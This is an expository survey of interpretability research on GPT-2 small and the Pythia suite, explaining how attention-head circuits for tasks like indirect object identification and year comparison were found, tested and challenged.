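EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute, built Pythia to answer questions about training. Biderman and colleagues wanted models of many sizes, all trained on the same public text in the same order, with copies (checkpoints) saved throughout training. They found no existing family that met all these conditions. GPT-2 had one public checkpoint per model, and the best of the alternatives they compared, GPT-Neo, had about 30.

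Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model. The first is the untrained network, ten more come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. The training text comes from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English documents. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million weights to 12 billion. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate documents. It later added models with 14 and 31 million weights at the request of researchers who wanted to scale up sparse autoencoders, according to the project notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The models and checkpoints are free to use under the Apache 2.0 licence.

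EleutherAI also provides a tool that shows the contents of every training batch. If a head starts to work between steps 2,000 and 3,000, a researcher can look up the roughly two billion tokens the model was trained on between those steps.

Because the order of the training text is fixed, researchers can also change part of the text and measure the effect. For models of four sizes, Biderman and colleagues went back to the point where 7 per cent of training remained and repeated the rest with the same text, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On a test of which pronoun goes with which occupation, the retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often, and the largest, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Since nothing else in the text had changed, the pronouns must have caused the difference. The researchers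 measured only the models' answers. Comparing circuits in the original and retrained models would show which parts of the model the new pronouns affected.

Pythia also differs from GPT-2 in ways that affect circuits. In GPT-2, a layer's MLP reads the residual stream after that layer's attention heads have written to it. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP read the stream at the same time, so a head can't pass information to the MLP in its own layer. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the initial stream, and heads can copy it. Pythia uses position only when a head compares two tokens. So even if both models predict the right name, they may not be able to do it with the same connections.

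Some differences between GPT-2 and Pythia help researchers test explanations. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others are ablated. They suspect the cause is dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia without dropout, so if Pythia also has such heads, dropout can't be the whole explanation.

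### More seeds

The original Pythia suite has one training run per size and dataset, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a circuit would form again from a different random start. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, bringing the total at those sizes to 50. Each new run uses the original settings but has its own starting weights and arrangement of the training text.

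If two of these models differ, the cause could be their starting weights or the order of their training text. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists six further runs with 160 million parameters that separate these causes. Three change only the order of the text, and the other three only the starting weights.

Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten similar runs for GPT-2, in which other researchers retrained the small and medium versions from scratch and saved 600 checkpoints from each run. These are new models with GPT-2's design, so researchers can't use them to learn how OpenAI's own models developed.

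### Known flaws

Anyone comparing Pythia models needs to know which release a study used. In the first release, three model sizes used training batches twice as large as the others did. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, also fell to zero in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value in the rest. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite and replaced the public models in March 2023. Biderman and colleagues repeated their analyses on the new models and found no significant change in their results. The old models remain available with "v0" in their names. EleutherAI had also renamed the models in January 2023, so "Pythia-125M" in an early study is the model now called Pythia-160M.

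One remaining inconsistency is that EleutherAI trained Pythia-1B in a number format called bf16 and all the other sizes in fp16. Both formats store a number in 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range with less precision. According to the project notes, EleutherAI switched because the loss jumped late in the fp16 run and did not recover. The Pythia paper lists only fp16 in its training settings.

Pythia models of different sizes also differ in how many layers and heads they have. Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total, while Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, or 128. If a study finds a circuit in one but not the other, the cause could be the number of layers or heads as well as the number of weights.

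Training of the standard models ended before they had gone through all of the Pile, which has about 334 billion tokens, so a phrase can appear in the published text even if a model was never trained on it. Biderman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to count words in the actual training batches.

Among the extra runs, two of the ten at 410 million weights are outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and they scored unusually far from the average on standard tests. A researcher who studied only one of them could mistake an accident of training for a general fact about Pythia. Models above 410 million weights, including Pythia-1B, have no extra runs.

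The flaw in GPT-2's records is minor. Early publications listed the small and medium versions as having 117 and 345 million weights, but OpenAI later explained that these counts were wrong. The correct figures are 124 and 355 million, and both sets of numbers refer to the same models.

### Which questions each can answer

| Question | Toy model | GPT-2 and Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Do researchers know the rule in advance? | Yes, because they chose the task. | Sometimes they know which answer is right, as with the two names, but there is no formula for English as a whole. |
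| Can they try every input? | Often, as with modular addition. | No. They have to choose a sample of sentences. |
| Can they find out whether a part has other jobs? | Only among the tasks they trained the network on, usually just one. | Yes, by testing it on other tasks, though they can never test them all. |
| Can they see when a part formed? | Yes, if they save copies during training. | Yes in Pythia. Not in OpenAI's GPT-2 models. |
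| Can they study the effect of word frequency? | Only if they make some inputs more common than others. | Yes in Pythia. In GPT-2 they can only estimate frequencies from other text. |
| Can they study real grammar? | No. | Yes, including subject-verb agreement. |

Researchers can use Pythia to study how the frequency of words in the training text relates to a model's accuracy, which they could not do with a model trained only on modular addition. Biderman and colleagues asked Pythia models to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50, and counted how often the first number had appeared in the text that each checkpoint had read. When the prompt included four worked examples, the fully trained model with 12 billion weights was 75.6 percentage points more accurate on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth, up from a gap of 13.2 points at step 13,000. In Nanda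 and colleagues' modular addition network, every number appears in the same number of possible pairs, so there was no difference in frequency to study.

The result doesn't prove that frequency caused the gap, because common numbers such as 1 and 10 are also easy to multiply by. Pythia-160M had a much smaller gap of 8.6 points, but models with fewer than a billion weights rarely got the arithmetic right at all, so the smaller gap doesn't show that small models treat rare and common numbers alike.

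The study also shows why checkpoints need careful reading. Biderman and colleagues report that the link between frequency and accuracy appears after step 65,000, in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. But in their multiplication results, the 2.8-billion-weight model already had an accuracy gap of 33.6 points at step 39,000, which looks more like gradual growth than a sudden change. Researchers can also use checkpoints to study when and how gradually a single head develops, and they have traced the origins of several circuits to the first few thousand steps.

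### Has the work moved on?

Researchers' work on toy models, on GPT-2 and Pythia, and on larger models has overlapped in time rather than progressing steadily from one to the next. Wang and colleagues published their GPT-2 circuit in 2022, before the modular addition study of 2023, and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both. Also in 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. In their work on GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues cited the Chinchilla study as evidence that the methods extend to models with billions of weights.

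Researchers also still study toy models. McCracken and colleagues published work on modular addition in 2025, as did He and colleagues in 2026. Researchers appear to choose between the two kinds of model based on the question they want to answer.

Researchers also still use Pythia. Yao and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in it in 2026. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) used checkpoints from three Pythia models to test how well recent weight changes predict the next ones. It is a study of training rather than circuits, but it names Pythia as the most prominent suite for research on how abilities and circuits form.

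Measuring how much circuit research has moved to newer open models, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, would require a count of recent papers, which these examples don't provide. Researchers have good reasons to switch for some questions, because they can ablate and patch any model whose weights they can download, and the newer models can do many tasks at which GPT-2 small fails.

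The newer families are less useful for questions about training, because their developers do not publish the full training text along with regular checkpoints. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Amber, from the LLM360 project, are closer replacements for Pythia, and EleutherAI lists both among the projects that Pythia inspired. Additional runs of the same model from different random seeds are harder to find. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a group that trained ten models with the Llama-2-7B design from different seeds, but that group had not released its checkpoints.

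## How does GPT-2 small choose the right name?

GPT-2 small picks the right name mostly by ruling out the one that appears twice. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated. Others carry that information to the final "to", and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", into the prediction. Wang and colleagues found this circuit in 2022 by tracing the computation backwards from the model's output. Other researchers have since retested the circuit, explained some of its odder parts and found sentences on which it fails.

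### The task and the sentences

Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and John is the subject. The model has to make its prediction at "to".

One of the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues filled in was "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every one of these words is a single token, so the same position plays the same role in all sentences from one template. Each template comes in two orders. In ABBA sentences the right name comes first, as in "Mary and John", and in BABA sentences it comes second, as in "John and Mary". (The last letter stands for the missing answer.)

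Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but its average probability was 49 per cent, since words like "the" and "her" can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower success rate of 79.7 per cent from its own run of the task. That would make sense if the right name had to outscore every other word, not just the other name.

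For mean ablation, the researchers averaged each head's output over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". These sentences don't repeat a name, so they have no single right answer. In an early version of the study, the researchers averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, which always repeat a name, and ablating the heads that detect repetition seemed to have very little effect. They also took each average within a single template to keep the grammar constant.

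### Starting at the output

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the prediction directly. Using path patching, they took each head's direct contribution to the logits at "to" and replaced it with its value on a three-name sentence. Only a few heads had a large effect. Heads are labelled by layer and then by head number, both counted from zero. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, so these heads normally push the prediction towards "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two normally push the prediction away from "Mary".

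The three helpful heads are the name movers. From "to", they attend to the right name with an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's score. To test the heads' parameters, the researchers took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, passed it through a head's output-value matrix and then through the matrix that produces the logits, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95 per cent of the time for every name mover, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

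A name mover therefore copies whatever name it attends to, but this doesn't explain why it attends to "Mary". Its attention depends on a query at "to" and a key at each earlier word. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes "Mary" in the example, it hasn't reached either "John" yet, and nothing at "Mary" can mark it as the answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that the keys probably held little useful information, so they concentrated on the query.

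*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model with one layer and one attention head, trained on a simplified version of the task. Without help from earlier layers, the head attended about equally to both names, and the model gave each a probability of about 50 per cent. It had learned to copy names from the sentence but couldn't also select the right one.

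### Steering attention away from John

In GPT-2 small, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 supply the missing information by writing into the residual stream at "to", where the name movers form their queries. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four heads to these queries at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

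The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and their output contains two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, "John", and the position signal indicates where that name first occurred. Both normally steer the name movers away from the first "John", so the researchers had to make the signals conflict to measure each one separately.

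They did this by running the model on the original sentence but taking the S-inhibition heads' output from a different one. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name, but its first "John" is where "Mary" was in the original. The token signal stays the same and the position signal now steers the name movers away from "Mary". A sentence about Alice and Tom in which Tom gives the drink does the opposite, keeping the position and changing the name. The average logit differences were:

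| Repeated name in the token signal | Original position signal | Swapped position signal |
|---|---|---|
| John, as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model prefers "John". Swapping the position signal alone is enough to make it choose the wrong name, even while the token signal is still correct. The two effects roughly add up:

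logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the swapped one. T is 1 for "John", 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". With a swapped position and the original name, the formula gives −1.32, not far from the measured −0.99. Its average error is 7 per cent of the normal logit difference. Position has more than twice as much weight in the formula as the name.

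The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of the subject rather than their absolute positions in the sentence. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output from sentences that had a longer opening but the same distance between the mentions, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57.

### Noticing the repetition

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" rather than the first, so some earlier head must already have written the position of the first "John" at the second. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads, which detect the repetition in two different ways.

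Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are duplicate token heads. At the second "John", they attend straight back to the first.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, a type that researchers first described in small attention-only models. An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If a text contains "John went" and then "John" again, the head attends from the second "John" to "went" and raises the score of "went" as the next word. This depends on previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11 in this circuit), which record at "went" that the preceding word was "John". The induction head at the second "John" then attends to the position with that record.

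The induction head attends to "went", the word right after the first "John", so its output can indicate where that "John" was. This position helps the model choose between Mary and John, whereas predicting "went" would not. Wang and colleagues checked this by patching the output of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore supply the position signal and hardly any of the token signal, which the S-inhibition heads could read directly at the second "John".

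Three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, and so how strongly those heads attend to the second "John". Head 0.10 resembles a duplicate token head, and the other two resemble induction heads. Their attention is more spread out, though, and the researchers call them "fuzzy".

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested whether the heads do the same things outside IOI, using strings of 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to duplicates. Head 0.10 failed the duplicate test. On ordinary web text it attends mostly to the current word, though it does look back when that word is a repeated name.

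### Heads that lower the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, attend to the same name as the name movers ("Mary") but lower its score. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge its predictions, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that on ordinary text, when earlier parts of the model predict a word that already appears in the text, head 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts may predict "love" again, and the head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything from the head's output except this behaviour, they kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions.

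In IOI sentences, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers predict that name and it already appears in the text. The head improves the model's predictions on text in general, but a study limited to this task would make it look harmful.

### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, even though these heads write the answer.

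Other heads had made up for the loss. The negative name movers pushed less strongly against "Mary", and 10.7 began to push towards it. Several heads that had contributed little before became the main source of the right answer. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effects that didn't already belong to another group, and called them backup name movers. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like regular name movers even before the ablation. Two more attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

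This was the first known case of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for the loss of earlier ones.

Copy suppression explains part of this backup behaviour. With the name movers ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the ablation and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation. The backup heads compensate through a different mechanism. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause of backup behaviour, is therefore not necessary for the part due to copy suppression.

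It is tempting to picture the backup heads as switching on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. Ablation usually compares two states, with the part and without it, and two points can't distinguish a sudden switch from a steady response. They instead varied the strength of the signal in an important part, written λ. At λ = 1 the part has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on a contrasting sentence, and λ = 0 is halfway between. Within that range, they found that a later part's contribution to the answer often follows a straight line:

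contribution = own + γ · λ

Suppose a head has an own value of 0.2 and a slope γ of −0.3 (both numbers are invented). It contributes −0.1 when the signal is normal, 0.2 when it is neutral and 0.5 when it is reversed. Ablation would make this head appear to compensate, though it responds to the signal in the same way in all three cases.

Ahmad and colleagues could apply their method to ten heads in the IOI circuit. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. This agrees well with copy suppression, in which the opposition is present from the start and ablation only removes it. Some of the backup behaviour may still need another explanation, because the other three heads did not follow the line and most of the study's evidence comes from a true-or-false task in four larger models.

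### How many heads are in the circuit?

Here are all the heads, roughly in the order in which information passes through them:

| Type | Heads | Where they act | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went", some of them only weakly |
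| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

That makes 26 heads in seven classes, the number Wang and colleagues give in the first version of their paper. It is 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads. Because the circuit uses each head only at certain words, it contains 1.1 per cent of all possible pairs of a head and a token position. The abstract of the conference version gives 28 heads, also in seven classes. Wang and colleagues do not explain the change in either place. The eight backup heads were an arbitrary selection, so the exact total doesn't mean very much.

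### How the circuit did in tests

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from the whole model's 3.56. The circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 87 per cent. But they left all the MLPs running normally, so this figure measures the 26 heads and every MLP together.

A simpler circuit came even closer, with a logit difference 0.1 away from the model's. It had 13 heads and left out the backup heads, negative name movers and fuzzy heads. Removing both negative name movers from the full circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, higher than the whole model's.

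The completeness test distinguished the two circuits more clearly. When the researchers removed the name movers, the 13-head circuit diverged from the model, which still had backup heads to replace them. The full circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time.

The full circuit failed under the greedy search, doing about as badly as the 13-head circuit. The gap between the full circuit and the model reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. (The faithfulness figure is also 87 per cent, by coincidence.) One of the sets the researchers list contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mixed types of head in this way, the researchers could not clearly tell what the circuit was missing.

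Every head made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the original score in at least one minimality test, but the heads varied widely in importance. Removing all four S-inhibition heads reduced the circuit's logit difference to 0.24, and restoring 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the largest change found was from 0.45 to 0.41.

They also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model rules out names that appear twice, repeating the right name should cause more errors. In "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to", the right name is "Mary". On sentences like this, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra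 sentence alone did not cause the errors.

The prediction was right, but Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result also reveals a gap in their explanation, because a model that discarded every repeated name would have none left to choose in these sentences, yet GPT-2 small still gave the right name a higher probability more than three-quarters of the time. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", but they did not work out how the model chooses between the two repeated names.

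### What the study left unexplained

The largest gap concerns the MLPs. Ablating the first one makes the model favour "John" instead. Ablating any single later one has little effect, but ablating all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. McDougall and colleagues treat the first MLP's output as the model's real vector for each word. If that is right, it would explain why everything else depends on this MLP.

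Wang and colleagues also left several questions about the heads open:

- They did not find out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".
- They showed that the induction heads help to supply a position signal, but not how the later heads extract a position from an output that normally promotes the next word.
- They did not check in the weights of the duplicate token heads that these heads really compare words for a match.
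- They did not study what layer normalisation contributes.

### Failures on ordinary sentences

Faithfulness is an average, so a circuit can score well and still fail badly on particular sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. This divergence is zero when the predictions agree completely. The paper used resample ablation on a million pairs, each containing an IOI sentence and a replacement sentence.

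In one version of the test, the replacement sentence differed only in the names. The average divergence was 0.59, but the maximum was 8.83. In one of the worst cases, Stephen and Jacob "had a lot of fun at the house" and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", with a logit 6.5 higher than that of any other word.

In a harsher version of the test, the place and object could change too. The average divergence rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's first choice was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". In the replacement sentence, Daniel gives a drink after Samuel and Adam have gone to the garden, so "them" would be a natural ending. Parts outside the circuit apparently still affect the answer. The researchers defend the harsher test on the grounds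 that the published explanation doesn't depend on the place or object. But the test corrupts more information than the circuit was meant to account for, so the failures with matched sentences are stronger evidence against the circuit.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, and they suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. Seven of the ten worst matched cases do have one of these objects, though they are only two of the eight in the test. But all ten also contain the phrase "had a lot of fun", and in the harsher test four of the ten worst sentences involve a basketball. When the researchers grouped the harsher test's results by object, "kiss" and "necklace" again did especially badly, as did some other combinations of object and place. Nobody has yet identified the parts responsible.

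A circuit can pass this test. The same researchers applied it to another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes phrases like "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. With matched replacements, its average divergence was 0.08 and its maximum only 0.60.

### Different circuits for different sentences

Averaging can also hide cases where the model reaches the same answer in different ways. Wang and colleagues looked for one circuit across all 15 templates and both name orders. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each sentence that the model got right.

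Their method needs only one run of the model per sentence. If a head attends from "to" to "Mary", for example, the method splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier parts of the model, then splits each contribution along the directions to which the head's query-key matrix responds. It removes the most influential pieces one at a time until the head's attention to "Mary" is no longer above a set threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this for the heads that produced those signals builds a circuit.

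When the researchers grouped GPT-2 small's circuits by similarity, they fell into two clear families, one for ABBA sentences and one for BABA. The wording of the template made little difference. (In Pythia-160M it was the other way round, with families that followed the wording.)

Many signals were common to both the ABBA and BABA families, but name mover 9.9 received very different ones in each. In the BABA sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and the match makes 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA sentence, the right name is the first of the pair, so this can't work, and 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel and repeated structures.

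This complicates the original account. Wang and colleagues set the name movers' keys aside because the right name comes early in the sentence. But in a BABA sentence, "Jack" comes before "Kelly", so the model can mark "Kelly" as the second name as soon as it processes it, and Franco and colleagues found that it does. The model therefore favors a name in a particular position as well as avoiding the repeated one.

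The labels are less certain than the signals. A language model wrote each label after seeing text that strongly activated the signal, and another test checked whether the label fitted such text better than random text. In GPT-2 small, the labels for 63 per cent of the signals passed, and Franco and colleagues call the labels suggestive rather than conclusive. Their method can find that an MLP sent a signal, but not what caused the MLP to send it.

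Two families of circuits may still solve the task in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar case in Pythia models that copied sequences of common or rare words. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other kind of word, and the study found no reliable evidence that the model handled the two differently. In GPT-2 small, the different signals arriving at head 9.9 are better evidence of a real difference than different connections alone would be. A direct test would be to run the ABBA circuit on BABA sentences and the BABA circuit on ABBA sentences, and see whether each still picks the right name.

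## Does a part of a pretrained model do one job or many?

Some attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia have one general job that helps with many tasks, and others have several jobs that seem unrelated. In a network that only adds numbers, any useful part must help with addition. But GPT-2 small learned from many kinds of text, so a head that copies names in sentences about Mary and John may do something else entirely in a recipe. Studying one task can't show whether a head has other jobs, so researchers have tested known circuits on new prompts, compared the circuits for different tasks, and examined what single heads do across ordinary text.

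### Choosing a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 makes sense. They generated 10,000 such sentences using 120 nouns for things with a duration, such as wars and dynasties.

With so many right answers, comparing the scores of two words would miss most of the behaviour. The researchers used the probability difference instead, where p(y) is the probability of ending year y:

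probability difference = sum of p(y) for y > 32 − sum of p(y) for y ≤ 32

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent. A model that always answered "99" would also do well, so a second test measured the cutoff by subtracting the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it. The average difference was 6.0 per cent, which shows that the model uses the start year.

Path patching with sentences whose start year ends in 01 revealed the circuit. A part that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which makes many wrong answers more likely. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) contribute most to the answer. But an MLP can't read "32" from an earlier position, so attention heads have to bring that number to the last position. Seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) attend to "32" and write a signal that, on its own, would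 make "32" the prediction.

The MLPs turn that signal into higher scores for larger numbers. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after the start year. MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 of those years, which makes sense because the events rarely last longer. MLP 8 works mainly through the other three. Patching its route to them lowered performance by 39 per cent, while patching its direct route to the output lowered it by 14 per cent.

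No single neuron can compare years with the start year on its own. Each neuron only scales a fixed vector, so the relative sizes of its effects on different years are the same for every start year. The summed outputs of the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons produce a rough greater-than pattern, and including more neurons sharpens it.

Hanna and colleagues tested the whole circuit by letting only its connections carry information from the original sentence and giving everything else the 01 version. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, about nine-tenths of the full model's. When they instead gave only the circuit the 01 version, the difference fell to −36.6 per cent, meaning the wrong years were more likely than the right ones.

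The researchers could not say exactly how the MLPs compare numbers. The vectors arriving at the MLPs are arranged in order of start year, which resembles the circles in the modular addition network. However, removing the directions that carry this order had little effect on the answers. An orderly arrangement of numbers inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to calculate.

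### The circuit on other prompts

The same circuit works on some other sentences. It recovered 88.9 per cent of GPT-2 small's performance on a price range ("from $ 17YY to $ 17", where YY stands for two digits) and 98.8 per cent on an event that "started" in one year and "ended" in another. It recovered only 67.8 per cent on a rising list of years, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3 per cent.

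GPT-2 small also uses this circuit where it shouldn't. When a sentence gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model still predicts a later year, using the same circuit. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which should count down. When the prompt is "17YY is smaller than 17", a larger number would be right, but the model repeats YY and relies on different heads and MLPs.

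Calling this GPT-2's circuit for "greater than" would therefore be misleading. Hanna and colleagues place it somewhere between memorisation and real mathematical ability. The MLPs might only store a list of later years for each start year, but the model can find the relevant number and use that list in several kinds of sentences.

Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit. In the year prompt, "17" occurs twice and "32" follows the first occurrence, so attending to the token after the earlier "17" would find the start year. Merullo and colleagues saw induction heads do this in GPT-2 medium.

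### Names and coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for a question about colours. Each prompt begins with one solved example, then describes three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Across 1,000 such prompts, the model's answer was always one of the three colours on the table, but it was correct only 49.6 per cent of the time.

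In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and mover heads at the end copy a word into the prediction. The circuits differ in how they use the repetition. With names, S-inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated one, while with objects, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 collect information about the object in the question and help the mover heads find its colour. Blocking these three "content gatherer" heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35 per cent, close to guessing among three colours.

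The indirect object identification (IOI) and colour circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, or 78 per cent. Only the IOI circuit uses the three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover head, and only the colour circuit uses the three content gatherers. The percentage depends on the cutoff for including a head. Merullo and colleagues counted the top 2 per cent of heads at each step, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure overlap.

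They then intervened on the four heads that the colour circuit lacked. The S-inhibition heads already attended to the wrong colours, but also to the right one. When they forced all four heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent with no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5 per cent when they changed only the S-inhibition heads and 78.1 per cent when they changed only the negative mover.

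This repair is impractical because whoever sets the attention must already know which colours are wrong. The negative mover's share of the improvement is also unsurprising, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The S-inhibition heads provide better evidence, because after the change the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The connection between the two types of head therefore works on this task, even though the model doesn't normally use it well there.

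Other pairs of tasks had less in common. In GPT-2 medium, the greater-than circuit had 18 parts, of which three also belonged to the IOI circuit and four to the colour circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 parts, all mover heads, with both. Merullo and colleagues write that the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small have essentially no overlap, but heads 5.5 and 6.9 appear in both published lists.

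Larger models may also share fewer heads between tasks. In a preliminary comparison, five of the ten heads with the most direct influence on names in GPT-2 Large were also among the ten with the most direct influence on colours. In GPT-2 XL, the two groups had no heads in common. Yet five of the ten name heads in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on colours, four as movers and one as a negative mover. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job and use different ones for different tasks.

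### One head across ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues started from a single head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, instead of a task. This head is one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, and its main job on ordinary text is copy suppression, which means lowering the score of a word the model is about to repeat.

The head's weights support this. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, when the head's query-key matrix is given a predicted word, it directs more attention to that word than to any other. The output-value matrix shows which scores the head lowers when it attends to a given word. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, that word is among the ten whose scores fall most.

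The figure of 76.9 per cent for how much of the head's effect this explains comes from removing everything else the head does. The researchers kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and from each of these only the part that lowered that token's own score. Then they calculated

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

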